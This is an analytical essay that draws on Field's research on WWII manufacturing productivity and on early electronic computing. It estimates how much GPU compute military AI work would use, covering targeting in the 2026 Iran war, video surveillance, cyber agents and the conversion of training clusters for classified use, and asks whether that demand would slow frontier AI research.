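Field (2023) finds in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* that productivity fell sharply during the war and had not fully recovered three years later. The table also includes growth rates from his other work for the periods before and after.

| Period | Growth in US manufacturing productivity, % per year |
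|---|---|
| 1919–1929 | 5.1 |
| 1929–1941 | 3.05 |
| 1941–1944 | −3.7 |
| 1941–1945 | −5.1 |
| 1941–1948 | −1.4 |
| 1949–1973 | 1.5 |

Manufacturing productivity fell 1.4% a year for seven years, leaving it about 9% lower than in 1941. If it had kept growing as it did in the 1930s, it would have been 24% higher than in 1941, so by that standard manufacturing lost about 27% of its potential productivity to the war. But growth might well have slowed without the war. If productivity had grown only 1.5% a year, as it did after 1949, the loss would have been 18%.

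Field's explanation is that factories suddenly had to make different products. In 1942 they removed machinery for peacetime goods, and experienced workers had to learn to make unfamiliar ones. Materials ran short, companies hoarded them, and production lines kept stopping. Productivity improved in 1943 as workers learned their new jobs, then fell again in 1944 when the armed forces wanted different products. The end of the war disrupted the factories again.

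During World War II, companies stopped learning how to make civilian goods better. *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field, 2018) describes how the car industry stopped making passenger cars in February 1942 and scrapped half-finished assemblies and many specialised tools. Design work on new models stopped for thirty months. The skills companies gained from war production often had little use afterwards, because nobody needed thousands of identical bombers or cargo ships again. Even among military aircraft, every model that saw significant use in the war had been designed before Pearl Harbor, and all but four had already flown.

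The size of the decline depends heavily on whether Field counts government-owned factories. In 2018 he estimated a fall of only 0.55% a year, using growth of 1.98% in output, 1.94% in labour and 3.90% in privately owned capital. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, adds government-owned plants, which raises capital growth to 6.75% and alone accounts for the new figure of −1.4%. But Field argues that much of this equipment was of little use after the war, and a great deal of it was scrapped or sold. Counting it as a full input in 1948 may therefore exaggerate the fall in manufacturing efficiency. The firmer finding is that output per hour of work hardly grew between 1941 and 1948, after growing by about 3.2% a year from 1929 to 1941.

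### Replies from other economists

Robert Gordon, an economic historian at Northwestern University, thinks the war permanently raised productivity because factories learned to produce more efficiently under pressure and "people do not forget". He estimates that productivity across the economy grew about 3.4% a year between 1940 and 1950. Field objects that unemployment was still close to 15% in 1940, so part of the rise came from putting idle factories back to work. He calculates that growth from 1941 to 1948 was at most 2.6% a year, slightly below his figure of 2.8% for 1929 to 1941. Productivity outside manufacturing did improve in the 1940s, mainly in shops, railways and utilities, which received little new equipment during the war.

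Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, gives the best evidence that wartime pressure can make factories more efficient. He studied monthly records from American aircraft plants. The government tended to send orders to plants it expected to perform well, so orders and productivity could rise together even if the orders didn't raise productivity. Ilzetzki therefore used changes in national production of broad types of aircraft, such as fighters or bombers, which depended mainly on military strategy. He found that each extra 1% of demand raised an average plant's productivity by about a third of a percent. The gains were 60% to 100% larger in plants already working close to capacity, which adopted production lines, subcontracted more work and tried to reduce absenteeism.

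Both economists can be right, because a factory can keep getting better at making each product and still lose efficiency when it switches. Suppose workers cut the time needed for one bomber from 100 hours to 50, then start on a new model that takes 160 hours at first and 80 by the end. They end up more productive than they were just before the switch only if the new bomber is worth more than 1.6 of the old ones. Field points out that the B-29 cost about three times as much as the B-24, but no market existed to show how much better it was. Munitions made up around 40% of manufacturing output in 1944, so this problem makes his estimates for the war years quite uncertain. It matters much less for the comparison between 1941 and 1948, since American factories were making mostly civilian goods in both years.

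Other historians largely accept Field's account but question how much it leaves out. In *Comments on Alexander Field*, Mitch (2025) finds the main argument convincing but asks whether the United States had better ways to mobilise and what the war did to research spending by companies and the government. In *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, Rockoff (2025) suggests that success in the war made engineers more confident and companies more willing to pay for research. His father, a rubber chemist, averaged 0.8 successful patent applications a year before the war, 0.5 during it and 1.8 afterwards. Rockoff found no sign that the later patents used specific wartime discoveries, and he thinks the growth of his father's company was probably the main reason for the increase. The confidence effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

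Field's evidence concerns factories, so it does not show that laboratories became less productive. His mechanism could still apply to an AI lab. If the armed forces asked for a targeting model in spring, a cyber model in summer and a logistics model in autumn, engineers would get better at each job and then have to start another. Skills specific to one military system would lose their value when the armed forces stopped using it. GPUs should hold their value better than a bomber factory's tools did, since most can return to general research.

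### Electronic computing

Electronic computing is the closest wartime parallel to AI, because engineers were building general tools for calculation while governments wanted answers to particular problems. Britain built Colossus to help break the Lorenz cipher, which the German high command used for its most important teleprinter messages. T. H. Flowers and his team at the Post Office's research station began work on it in early 1943. The first machine was processing messages at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in February 1944, and ten were in use by the end of the war. Colossus could count and compare symbols very quickly, but it was not a general-purpose computer.

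The American army paid for the ENIAC to calculate firing tables, which gunners used to aim at different ranges and in different conditions. Work started in mid-1943, and the machine cost nearly $500,000, over three times the first estimate. It was finished too late to produce any tables during the war. Its first major job, in December 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. The ENIAC was much more flexible than Colossus, although operators had to reset switches and cables for each new problem.

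Both machines applied existing knowledge. Physicists had already used electronic tubes to count particles in the 1930s, and the main question was whether thousands of tubes could work together reliably. Neither government would probably have paid for such an expensive test without the war. But the war also ended work elsewhere. Wiener's proposal was not pursued, MIT's own electronic project ended, and John Atanasoff left an unfinished electronic calculator at Iowa State College in 1942 to do military research. These projects had much less money than the ENIAC, so overall the war probably brought large electronic computers forward by several years.

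The ENIAC's builders came up with the most important new idea, which the army had not requested. By 1944 they saw that a computer should store its instructions in the same memory as its data, so that operators could change a program without rewiring the machine. They finished the ENIAC largely as planned because the army needed it, and saved the idea for their next machine. The deadline delayed the better design, but the engineers might not have found it so soon without building the ENIAC.

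Secrecy then determined who could learn from each project. John von Neumann described the stored-program design in a report of June 1945 that circulated widely, and the University of Pennsylvania taught a course on electronic computers in the summer of 1946. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge attended part of the course and had a working stored-program computer by 1949. Britain kept Colossus secret until the 1970s and dismantled most of the machines soon after the war. Flowers could not cite Colossus when he sought support for new computers, and engineers elsewhere could not learn from its design.

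The delay to computing was probably modest, though, because people could take their experience with them. Max Newman, who had led the section that used Colossus, started a computer project at Manchester, where engineers ran a stored-program computer in June 1948. Secrecy around a wartime AI lab might cause a longer delay if researchers could not leave it or if rival labs were trying to solve the same problems. Other researchers might then use scarce compute to rediscover an advance that one project already had.

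### Which kind of work frontier scaling resembles

Training a larger model with a proven method is much like making more penicillin. The lab knows roughly what to do, and scaling laws give it some idea of the result. The main difficulty is getting enough chips and power and keeping everything working together. Wartime funding could speed this up if it brought the lab more chips than the military took.

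However, most research compute goes to work other than final training runs. Some of that work is routine, but some experiments look for new ways to train models, and nobody can predict which will succeed. These experiments resemble the malaria search if researchers have many candidates and a good test, but are closer to the failed attempt to synthesise penicillin if researchers still have to work out what the problem is.

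A modest diversion would fall mainly on these experiments if the lab protected its next model. If final training runs use a tenth of the lab's R&D compute and it gives up a fifth of the total without cutting those runs, the compute for everything else shrinks by 22%. The lab should expect to lose about 22% of its useful results if researchers can't tell which experiments matter, but much less if they can rank them well and drop the worst.

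The lab might partly make up for the lost chips by using the rest better, just as the busiest aircraft plants made better use of what they had. But those plants were responding to more orders and often received new equipment and workers, while the lab would be under similar pressure with fewer resources.

The harm would also be easy to miss at first. A lab could keep releasing better models for a year or more by applying methods it had already found, just as radar engineers used prewar physics. The loss would appear later, when the lab had fewer new methods to apply. AI labs probably have a smaller reserve of unused discoveries than physicists had in 1940, because they usually try promising ideas within months.

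For the next model or two, frontier scaling therefore looks mostly like engineering, and a war that brought in more chips could speed it up. Over several years, scaling depends much more on open-ended experiments, which an official following Bush's first condition would find hard to approve. The OSRD paid for uncertain work on fission because its advisers could describe a bomb. An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method may have no weapon to describe, even if the idea would eventually improve every model the armed forces use.

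## How much computing military work would use

The Iran war of 2026 offers the best measure so far of how much compute a modern military campaign uses. It began on 28 February with Operation Epic Fury, an American air and missile campaign. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, this was when American forces first used AI at scale to select targets. The Pentagon has since disclosed how many targets it struck with AI's help and how many tokens some of its staff use each day, which is enough to make a rough estimate of the GPUs involved.

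### AI in the Iran war

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that planners used the Maven Smart System to pick out the most important targets and help choose weapons. In the declaration that the U.S. Department of Justice filed in the turbine lawsuit, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Grok had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. Claude may have done much of the targeting work, since The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

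Officials mainly praise AI's speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command that ran the campaign, said AI could do hours or days of his planners' work in seconds, according to Defense One (2026). But Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm to civilians.

The worst known error came on the first day, when two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, but The New York Times (2026) reported in March that military investigators held the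 United States responsible and suspected that outdated targeting data was the cause. The building had once been part of the military base next door, and a fence went up between them some time between 2013 and 2016.

An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the military's official target database, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

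Reports differ on how much AI was to blame. People involved in the military's review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site because records still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people working from old information. These accounts are compatible, because Maven passed on a wrong label and the staff who should have questioned it did not.

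None of these accounts involves a shortage of GPUs. Defense One argues that Maven let the process move faster than people could check it. Yet spending an hour reviewing each of the 2,000 targets would have required only about 21 people working at any one time over the four days. Even that many may have been hard to find, a problem that extra chips would not have solved. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that by 2017 he could barely fill targeting jobs.

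### From tokens to GPUs

Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, which Stanley equated to about 1.5 billion words or up to 6 million pages, Terrill reports. That averages about 23,000 tokens a second. Dividing this rate by the number of tokens one GPU can produce each second gives the number of GPUs needed.

The industry benchmark MLPerf measures that speed under fixed conditions. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists a result for 288 of the company's GB300 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model that anyone can download. Together, the GPUs produced 2.03 million tokens a second, or about 7,040 per GPU, while answering users promptly. At that rate, just over three GPUs could handle the average load on the top-secret network.

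Three GPUs is a minimum. A GPU produces the most tokens when it works on many requests together, but each user then waits longer for a reply. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cuts the output of each GPU from about 5,900 to 200. Classified data centres may also have older chips. Analysts do not spread their work evenly over the day, so a network also needs spare capacity for its busiest moments. The table allows for a peak of ten times the average, equivalent to the whole day's work arriving in under two and a half hours.

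| Conditions | Tokens per second per GPU | GPUs for the average load | GPUs for a tenfold peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, ordinary replies | 7,040 | 3.3 | 33 |
| GB300, fast replies | 3,610 | 6.4 | 64 |
| H200, an older chip, ordinary replies | 556 | 42 | 416 |
| Very fast replies, from SemiAnalysis | 200 | 116 | 1,157 |

The H200 figure comes from results NVIDIA published in 2025. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so that row converts directly into the H100-equivalents that Epoch AI uses. At the tenfold peak, the top-secret network would need 0.4% of the imagined cluster of 100,000 GPUs. The last row gives 1% to 3%, depending on how powerful those chips are.

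The GPU numbers in the table could also be too low, because Grok may need more computation per token than DeepSeek-R1. If it needs ten times as much, every number rises tenfold, and the H200 row reaches about 4% of the cluster. But the numbers could be too high, because the benchmark counts only tokens that the model writes, whereas Stanley's total probably includes the documents it reads. Reading takes much less GPU time per token, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another.

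AI companies handle far more tokens than this. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 43 trillion a day. That is more than 20,000 times the daily volume on the Pentagon's top-secret network, which Google would have processed in about four seconds. OpenAI said that month that software developers were sending 6 billion tokens a minute through its programming interface, a rate at which the network's daily volume would take 20 seconds. Both companies have probably grown a great deal since, which would make the military share smaller still.

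But the Pentagon's total is certainly higher than two billion. Stanley's figure covers one network, and the armed forces also run language models on their secret network and on unclassified networks, which have many more users. It leaves out cyber work, any training of the military version of Grok, and the specialised programs that pick out vehicles in video, whose work nobody counts in tokens. The figure dates from June, so use during the first week of strikes in March may have been higher or lower. Even if the missing uses added up to 99 times Stanley's figure, the average load would need only about 330 GB300s.

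Counting tokens per target is another way to allow for a bigger war. At two billion a day, Maven's users would have gone through 8 billion tokens in the 96 hours, or 4 million for each target. The ratio is crude because the armed forces also use Maven for readiness and recruitment. At that ratio, a war in which they struck 10,000 targets a day, 20 times the rate in Iran, would take 40 billion tokens a day. About 66 GB300s could supply those, or 660 at a tenfold peak, and the armed forces would run out of aircraft, missiles and crews long before they ran out of GPUs.

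### A thousand video feeds

Video probably needs more compute than text. Suppose the armed forces monitor video from 1,000 drone and surveillance cameras day and night. A small, fast program checks every frame for vehicles and people, and a larger vision-language model describes one frame a second from each camera.

The calculation depends on how finely the small program examines each frame. Detection programs often work on square images about 640 pixels wide. A high-definition frame is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, so covering it takes six such squares. According to NVIDIA's hub, one B200 GPU runs a detector called YOLO v11 M on 1,079 images a second, and 72 GB300s running the vision-language model Qwen3-VL answer 1,210 image queries a second.

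| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frames to examine | 1,000 cameras, 30 frames a second | 30,000 a second |
| Squares to examine | 6 per frame | 180,000 a second |
| Detection | 1,079 squares a second per GPU | 167 GPUs |
| Description | 1 frame a second per camera, 16.8 per GPU | 60 GPUs |
| Total with reserve | Half as many GPUs again | 340 GPUs |

This total is about 100 times the minimum for the top-secret network's text, but still less than 1% of the imagined cluster. The B200 and GB300 each have very roughly 2.5 times the raw processing power of an H100, so 340 of them equal about 850 H100s. The benchmarks used artificial images for the detector and pictures from an online shopping catalogue for Qwen3-VL, but hazy video of a mountain road may require slower models. The total also leaves out the computing needed to decompress the video and track an object from one camera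 to the next.

A wasteful design could use far more computing. If the armed forces ran the vision-language model on every square of every frame and wanted each answer within a second and a half, the same 1,000 cameras would need about 37,000 GB300s, almost the whole imagined cluster. Nobody would have good reason to do this, since successive frames are nearly identical, but the example shows that the number of cameras matters less than what the software does with each picture. An engineer who cut that work by nine-tenths would free more GPUs than most governments could requisition in a month.

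At the same speeds, a check for errors like the one in Minab would take little compute. Suppose the target database has 100,000 sites, and a model has to examine 100 recent pictures of each for signs such as a new fence. One rack of 72 GB300s could answer those 10 million queries in under two and a half hours. Getting recent pictures and correcting the records would take people much longer. After the strike, Central Command expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Even if Central Command repeated such a check every day, it would not need to take chips from a lab.

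### The Israeli military's use of commercial AI

Israel's war in Gaza is the clearest case of an army suddenly using much more commercial AI. Biesecker, Mednick and Burke (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the Israeli military used AI from Microsoft and OpenAI nearly 200 times as much in March 2024 as in the week before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The data it kept on Microsoft's servers had doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes. Davies and Abraham (2025), working from leaked documents, reported in the Guardian that the military's average monthly use of Microsoft's cloud storage was 60% higher in the first six months of the war than in the four months before it. They also reported that it used Microsoft's AI tools 64 times as much in March 2024 as in September 2023.

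The two multiples differ, probably because the reporters used different starting periods or counted different products. Either multiple shows that an army at war can expand its use of AI very fast when a cloud company already has the machines running. The Israeli military did so without taking over a data centre or waiting for Microsoft to build anything.

But neither multiple shows how many GPUs the army used, and the starting level seems to have been tiny. The Associated Press found that the military's overall use of Microsoft's servers rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war. If the total was still only two-thirds higher in March 2024, AI can have made up no more than about a third of 1% of the total before the war. A 200-fold rise from any larger share would have pushed the total up further. The stored data would fit on about 700 large hard drives.

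The Guardian reported in August 2025 that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held Israeli military data equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, and that an intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. If one GPU can transcribe 1,000 hours of speech in an hour, which good current software can probably manage, 1,000 GPUs could transcribe 200 million hours in a little over eight days. Keeping up with new calls would take far fewer GPUs.

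A severe test is to apply Israel's larger multiple, 200, to the American figure of two billion tokens a day, which gives 400 billion. The armed forces would then need about 660 GB300s on average and 6,600 at a tenfold peak. With H200s, the peak would take 83,000, most of the imagined cluster. But Stanley's two billion is already at or near a wartime level, whereas Israel's multiple measures growth from peacetime use. A further 200-fold rise would therefore require the Pentagon to find uses for AI that it did not have in the Iran war.

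### Cyber agents

Cyber work is the military use most likely to need compute on the scale of frontier research. An army has only so many photographs to sort in a day, but it can always make another attempt to find a flaw in an enemy's software or its own, and that attempt might succeed where earlier ones failed. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, can make such attempts around the clock, and a government can run thousands of them at once.

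*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, gives a sense of the cost. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that is meant to resist forgery by future quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate to become an American standard, and experts had been examining it for two years. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use.

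Anthropic takes in about two dollars for every dollar it spends on compute, so perhaps $50,000 of that price paid for computing. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, $50,000 buys about 16,700 hours, or 280 GPUs running for the full 60 hours. A single difficult cyber project can therefore occupy more GPUs than the top-secret network's entire text load, excluding peaks, under any of the assumptions in the table. The imagined cluster could run only about 360 projects of this size at once, and a cyber command could easily list 360 systems worth that effort, starting with the enemy's air defences and its own side's power grids, banks and weapons.

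HAWK may not be typical. It was an unusually hard mathematical problem, and the attack gave no access to enemy networks because nobody had yet deployed the method. Many flaws in ordinary software take far less computing to find. But that would lead a cyber command to search more programs, so its total demand for computing might not be lower.

Repeated attempts to find flaws in the same program bring diminishing returns. Suppose the program contains F flaws, and each attempt has a probability p of finding any particular one. After n attempts, the expected number found is F(1 − (1 − p)^n). With 100 flaws and a probability of 1%, the first attempt finds one flaw on average, the first 100 attempts find 63, and the next 100 find only 23 more. A sensible commander would move on to another program well before the 200th attempt. But there are always more programs to search, and every update to an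 old one may add new flaws. Both sides would also search the same widely used software, so each would fear that the other might find a flaw first.

The need for human labor might also limit demand for computing, since people still have to confirm flaws, install fixes and get into enemy networks. If a cyber command already has 500 confirmed flaws but only enough operators to exploit 20 of them, another 10,000 GPUs would add little that month. Better agents could take over some of this work, which would remove the limit and raise demand for computing again.

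Cyber work is also where taking chips from research would most weaken the military's own tools. The current model cannot find some flaws however many times it tries (p is zero), but a better model might find them in an afternoon. A cyber command that took a lab's research cluster to run today's agents could fall behind an enemy that used its chips to train better ones.

### The falling cost of a given capability

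The number of GPUs needed for any fixed task is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. At that pace, a search that costs $100,000 today would cost about $7,700 in a year and under $600 in two. A task that takes up the whole imagined cluster at the start of a three-year war might, by the end, cost only as much as using a few dozen GPUs does today.

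Part of this fall comes from using the same chips better. In NVIDIA's 2025 results, a GB300 running DeepSeek-R1 produced 2,907 tokens a second on the ordinary-reply test. In the newer results, the same type of GPU running the same model produced 7,040, or 2.4 times as many. New chips also help: NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* puts the output of the company's next system, Vera Rubin, at up to 3.7 times that of GB300s, although the gain on this particular test is 2.3 times. The rest of Epoch AI's 13-fold fall must come from other sources, mainly smaller models that can now do what only large ones could before.

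Armed forces may not get the full benefit of these gains, because a classified network with three-year-old chips and last year's model misses most of them until someone replaces the chips and the model. If a war stopped deliveries of new chips, only the improvements in software and models would remain, and those depend on continued research. A government short of chips therefore has a reason to protect some research, since a lab that makes its model twice as efficient doubles the useful output of every GPU the armed forces already have.

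Lower costs reduce the military's needs only if the amount of work stays roughly the same. The number of cameras and intercepted calls may double or triple in a war, but it will not grow 13-fold every year, so sorting the footage and calls should take fewer GPUs over time. A cyber command, however, would more likely spend the same money on 13 times as many attempts. Planners might also replace a single question to a chatbot with an agent that works for hours. SemiAnalysis reports that in its recordings of coding agents, the median request includes 140,000 tokens of input, as much as a long book. Most of that text repeats earlier requests, and a well-designed system could avoid reprocessing up to about 99% of it.

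Agents could raise ordinary military demand considerably. If 100,000 analysts and planners each ran agents that used 10 million tokens a day, they would use a trillion tokens a day in total, 500 times Stanley's figure. Without reuse, that would take about 1,600 GB300s on average and 16,000 when demand peaked at ten times the average. Efficient reuse might cut these numbers severalfold.

### Whether the Iran war slowed AI research

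Frontier labs showed no sign of slowing down because of the Iran war. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, five days after the first strikes, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April. Those dates are weak evidence about training during the war, because both companies must have done most of the work on those models before it began. The time horizons that METR measures are better evidence. They were still growing rapidly in November, by which time a long halt to research in the spring should have shown up as a gap.

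By the method used earlier for the imagined cluster, losing the 416 H200s in the table would have set back a lab with OpenAI's compute and growth at the end of 2025 by about an hour and a half. A delay that short would not be visible in release dates. The lack of a visible slowdown is therefore consistent with the token estimate, but also with military demand many times larger.

The armed forces' plans suggest that they expect to add computing capacity. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Army offered companies land at nine bases for commercial data centres. The Army will consider only proposals for data centres with their own power supply. These centres will take years to build, so the offer doesn't show what the Army would do in an emergency, but the Army would have less need of them if it planned to rely on seizing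 chips.

A war with China would require more computing than the Iran war did. American forces attacked Iran largely on their own schedule, with targets that analysts had been listing for years. Chinese forces would have far more ships, aircraft and mobile missile launchers, many of which would move every few hours, so each sighting would soon be out of date. China could attack American satellites and networks, and its hackers would keep American defenders busy from the first day. The war might also last much longer, giving commanders time to find new uses for AI.

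Text and video would need a modest amount of computing even with a rough allowance for all this. With 100 times the top-secret network's tokens, a tenfold allowance for peak demand and 10,000 cameras, the armed forces would need about 6,700 GB300-class GPUs, or about 17,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 1% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and losing it would set the company back two or three days. Counting the 100,000 analysts and planners with agents instead of the hundredfold increase in tokens raises the total to roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents and the delay to about a week.

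Cyber work could multiply these totals. A thousand simultaneous searches on the scale of the HAWK project would take about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or 16% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and would set the company back by a month and a half. Spread over the five leading labs, the same demand would delay each by less than two weeks. Ten thousand such searches would take more compute than any one lab had at that time, and a government could not find that much without cutting deeply into research, service to customers or both.

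## Whether training clusters can do military work

A lab's engineers could probably switch a training cluster to running finished models within a day or so, but getting the cluster's buildings, networks and staff approved for secret data could take a year or more. A government that took over a cluster would therefore have plenty of computing power at first but could safely run little secret work on it.

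### How the same chips train and run models

During training, every GPU in the cluster works on the same model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta organises this. The cluster holds 10 to 20 copies of the model, each spread over thousands of GPUs. Each copy processes its own share of the training text and calculates how the model's internal numbers should change to predict that text better. The copies then exchange their results and all make the same update. The whole step takes about 20 seconds. The next step normally can't start until the exchange is complete, so every machine has to wait for the slowest one (*When Scaling Fails*, 2026).

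Training clusters have very fast networks because of these exchanges. In simulations for *MCCL* (2026), a paper on software that speeds up the exchanges, communication took about 34% of training time for a Llama model and 65% for a DeepSeek model. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs several buildings, and the distance adds delay. At Meta, the delay between GPUs in different buildings was 30 times as long as between GPUs in the same rack.

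Inference needs much less coordination than training because one user's question doesn't depend on another's. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek served its models with groups of 32 GPUs that read prompts and groups of 144 that wrote answers. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs could hold about 570 such pairs. The network inside each group would still be busy, but the expensive links between groups and between buildings would carry very little traffic. A broken chip would interrupt one group instead of the whole cluster.

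The same chips can train and run models because running the model is the first step of each training calculation. A GPU runs the model on some text, then works backwards to find what to change. *Scaling Up Throughput-oriented LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) notes that inference, which means running a model, uses only the first step, and that engineers split a large model across GPUs in similar ways for both. Labs also do a lot of inference during training, since a model may learn by attempting thousands of tasks and having software score the attempts. *ModelLess* (2026) describes a system that lends GPUs serving customers to this kind of work, or to jobs that can wait. The changeover takes seconds.

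Memory limits how many users a converted cluster can serve. A server has to hold the model and a record, called the KV cache, of the text it has already processed for each user. Eight H200 GPUs have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory. If the model takes up 700 gigabytes and the cache for each user's documents takes up 4, the server can handle about 107 users at once. If the documents are twice as long, it can handle about half as many.

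Batching, or processing many requests together, raises a chip's output only up to a point. *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) reports that a server's total output rose from 479 tokens a second with two simultaneous requests to 9,379 with 512, but increased by less than 1% more with 768. A search through an archive can keep batches full all day, but twenty analysts who want instant answers can't fill one, so the server does far less work for them.

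Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Musk's lab rented to Anthropic in May 2026, shows how quickly a cluster can switch to different work. Musk said his company had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected to have access to more than 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 within the month, and planned to serve its paying subscribers with them. *Anthropic, SpaceX Deal Boosts Claude Compute and Points to Space-Based AI* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the chips included H100s, H200s and newer GB200s. Two competing companies therefore expected to complete the handover of a cluster twice the size of the imagined one within weeks, although they did not have to get it approved for secret data.

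### Converting a cluster for secret work

Rough wartime estimates for converting a cluster of 100,000 GPUs range from minutes for stopping the run to years for approving the system.

| Step | Likely time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Save and stop the training run | Minutes | Writing the model's state to storage |
| Partition the cluster | Hours to days | Wiping storage and closing outside connections |
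| Load approved models | Hours, or about a month for a new model | Testing and approving the model |
| Connect the data | Days by disk, weeks to months by secure line | Laying and encrypting the lines |
| Clear the staff | Weeks with borrowed staff, months with new clearances | Background checks |
| Accept the system for secret use | Perhaps three to six months with waivers, otherwise six months to three years | Inspections and paperwork |

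Stopping a training run is easy because the software is already built to handle frequent failures. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that something breaks every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Their system saves the model's state every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes. Even if the military cut the power without warning, the lab would lose at most about half an hour of training. With a few minutes' notice, it could save at the end of a step and lose almost nothing.

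Partitioning means dividing the cluster into groups for different models and users and blocking traffic between them. Small groups start much faster than a whole cluster. Meta's software needed about 200 seconds to connect 98,000 GPUs but 17 seconds to connect 16,000. The standard software took over four minutes to connect 96,000, according to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025). Moving the lab's own data out and checking that no outsider still has access would take longer than connecting the GPUs.

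Loading a model is also quick once it is approved. A one-terabyte file crosses a 100-gigabit line in 80 seconds. In a January 2026 memo, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, set a target of giving the armed forces the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He made this a primary criterion for future purchases, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The target is ambitious for any network that isn't already running a similar model.

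To receive secret data, the cluster would need its own encrypted lines or regular deliveries of disks. It would also need software that lets a model find and read military records. Fortune (2026) compares the companies that supply this, Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS), to the providers of radios and runways for a new warplane.

Clearing staff could take longer. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance rose between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. In a war, officials would do better to bring in people who are already cleared, even if they know less about the cluster, and let the lab's engineers advise them without seeing the data.

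The final step is an authority to operate, a formal decision that a system is safe enough to use. A first approval takes six months to three years, according to a government and industry group's playbook cited by FedTech (2025). The delay sometimes adds more than $1.5 million to a system's costs. Pentagon officials have been trying to speed up approvals. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Authority To Operate* reports that in April 2025 Katie Arrington, the acting chief information officer, announced a fast-track process that would use AI tools. In his memo, Hegseth called for offices to accept each other's approvals quickly, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. GovCIO's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway* reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer in 2026, said the overhaul was still under way.

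In the closest precedent, which began in 2022, Microsoft took 18 months to get a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 running on a network that only the American government could reach. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports that the work included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. The service went live in May 2024 and was in theory open to about 10,000 people, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it. *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (DefenseScoop, 2024) reports that Pentagon staff also had to wait for testing and accreditation. Microsoft's team was working in peacetime and had never attempted this before, so a repeat during a war might take three to six months if officials accepted more risk of leaks.

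A government that planned ahead would install secure lines, get staff security clearances and inspect the buildings while the lab kept training, and would stop the training run only when these were done. The lab would lose very little before the handover. If the government seized the chips first, they would sit idle or do unclassified work for months.

An 18-month conversion would also remove the main reason for diverting the cluster. In the time-to-payoff model, anything ready in 18 months keeps 47% of its value in a war expected to last two years, so the converted cluster would do no better than a new frontier model due at the same time. A three-month conversion keeps 88%. The case for taking a training cluster for secret work may depend more on how far officials will relax their security rules than on how many chips the cluster has.

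### The shortage of approved buildings

American spy agencies ran short of modern chips in 2026, although the secret text work measured so far would need only a tiny fraction of one lab's compute. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) explains that the agencies' chips must be kept in data centres physically separate from commercial ones, under stricter security. The agencies had not budgeted enough for facilities that could hold Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and a great deal of electricity. As a result, the CIA and the National Security Agency had trouble testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT. In May the White House approved a $9 billion request for more capacity, but Congress still had to agree.

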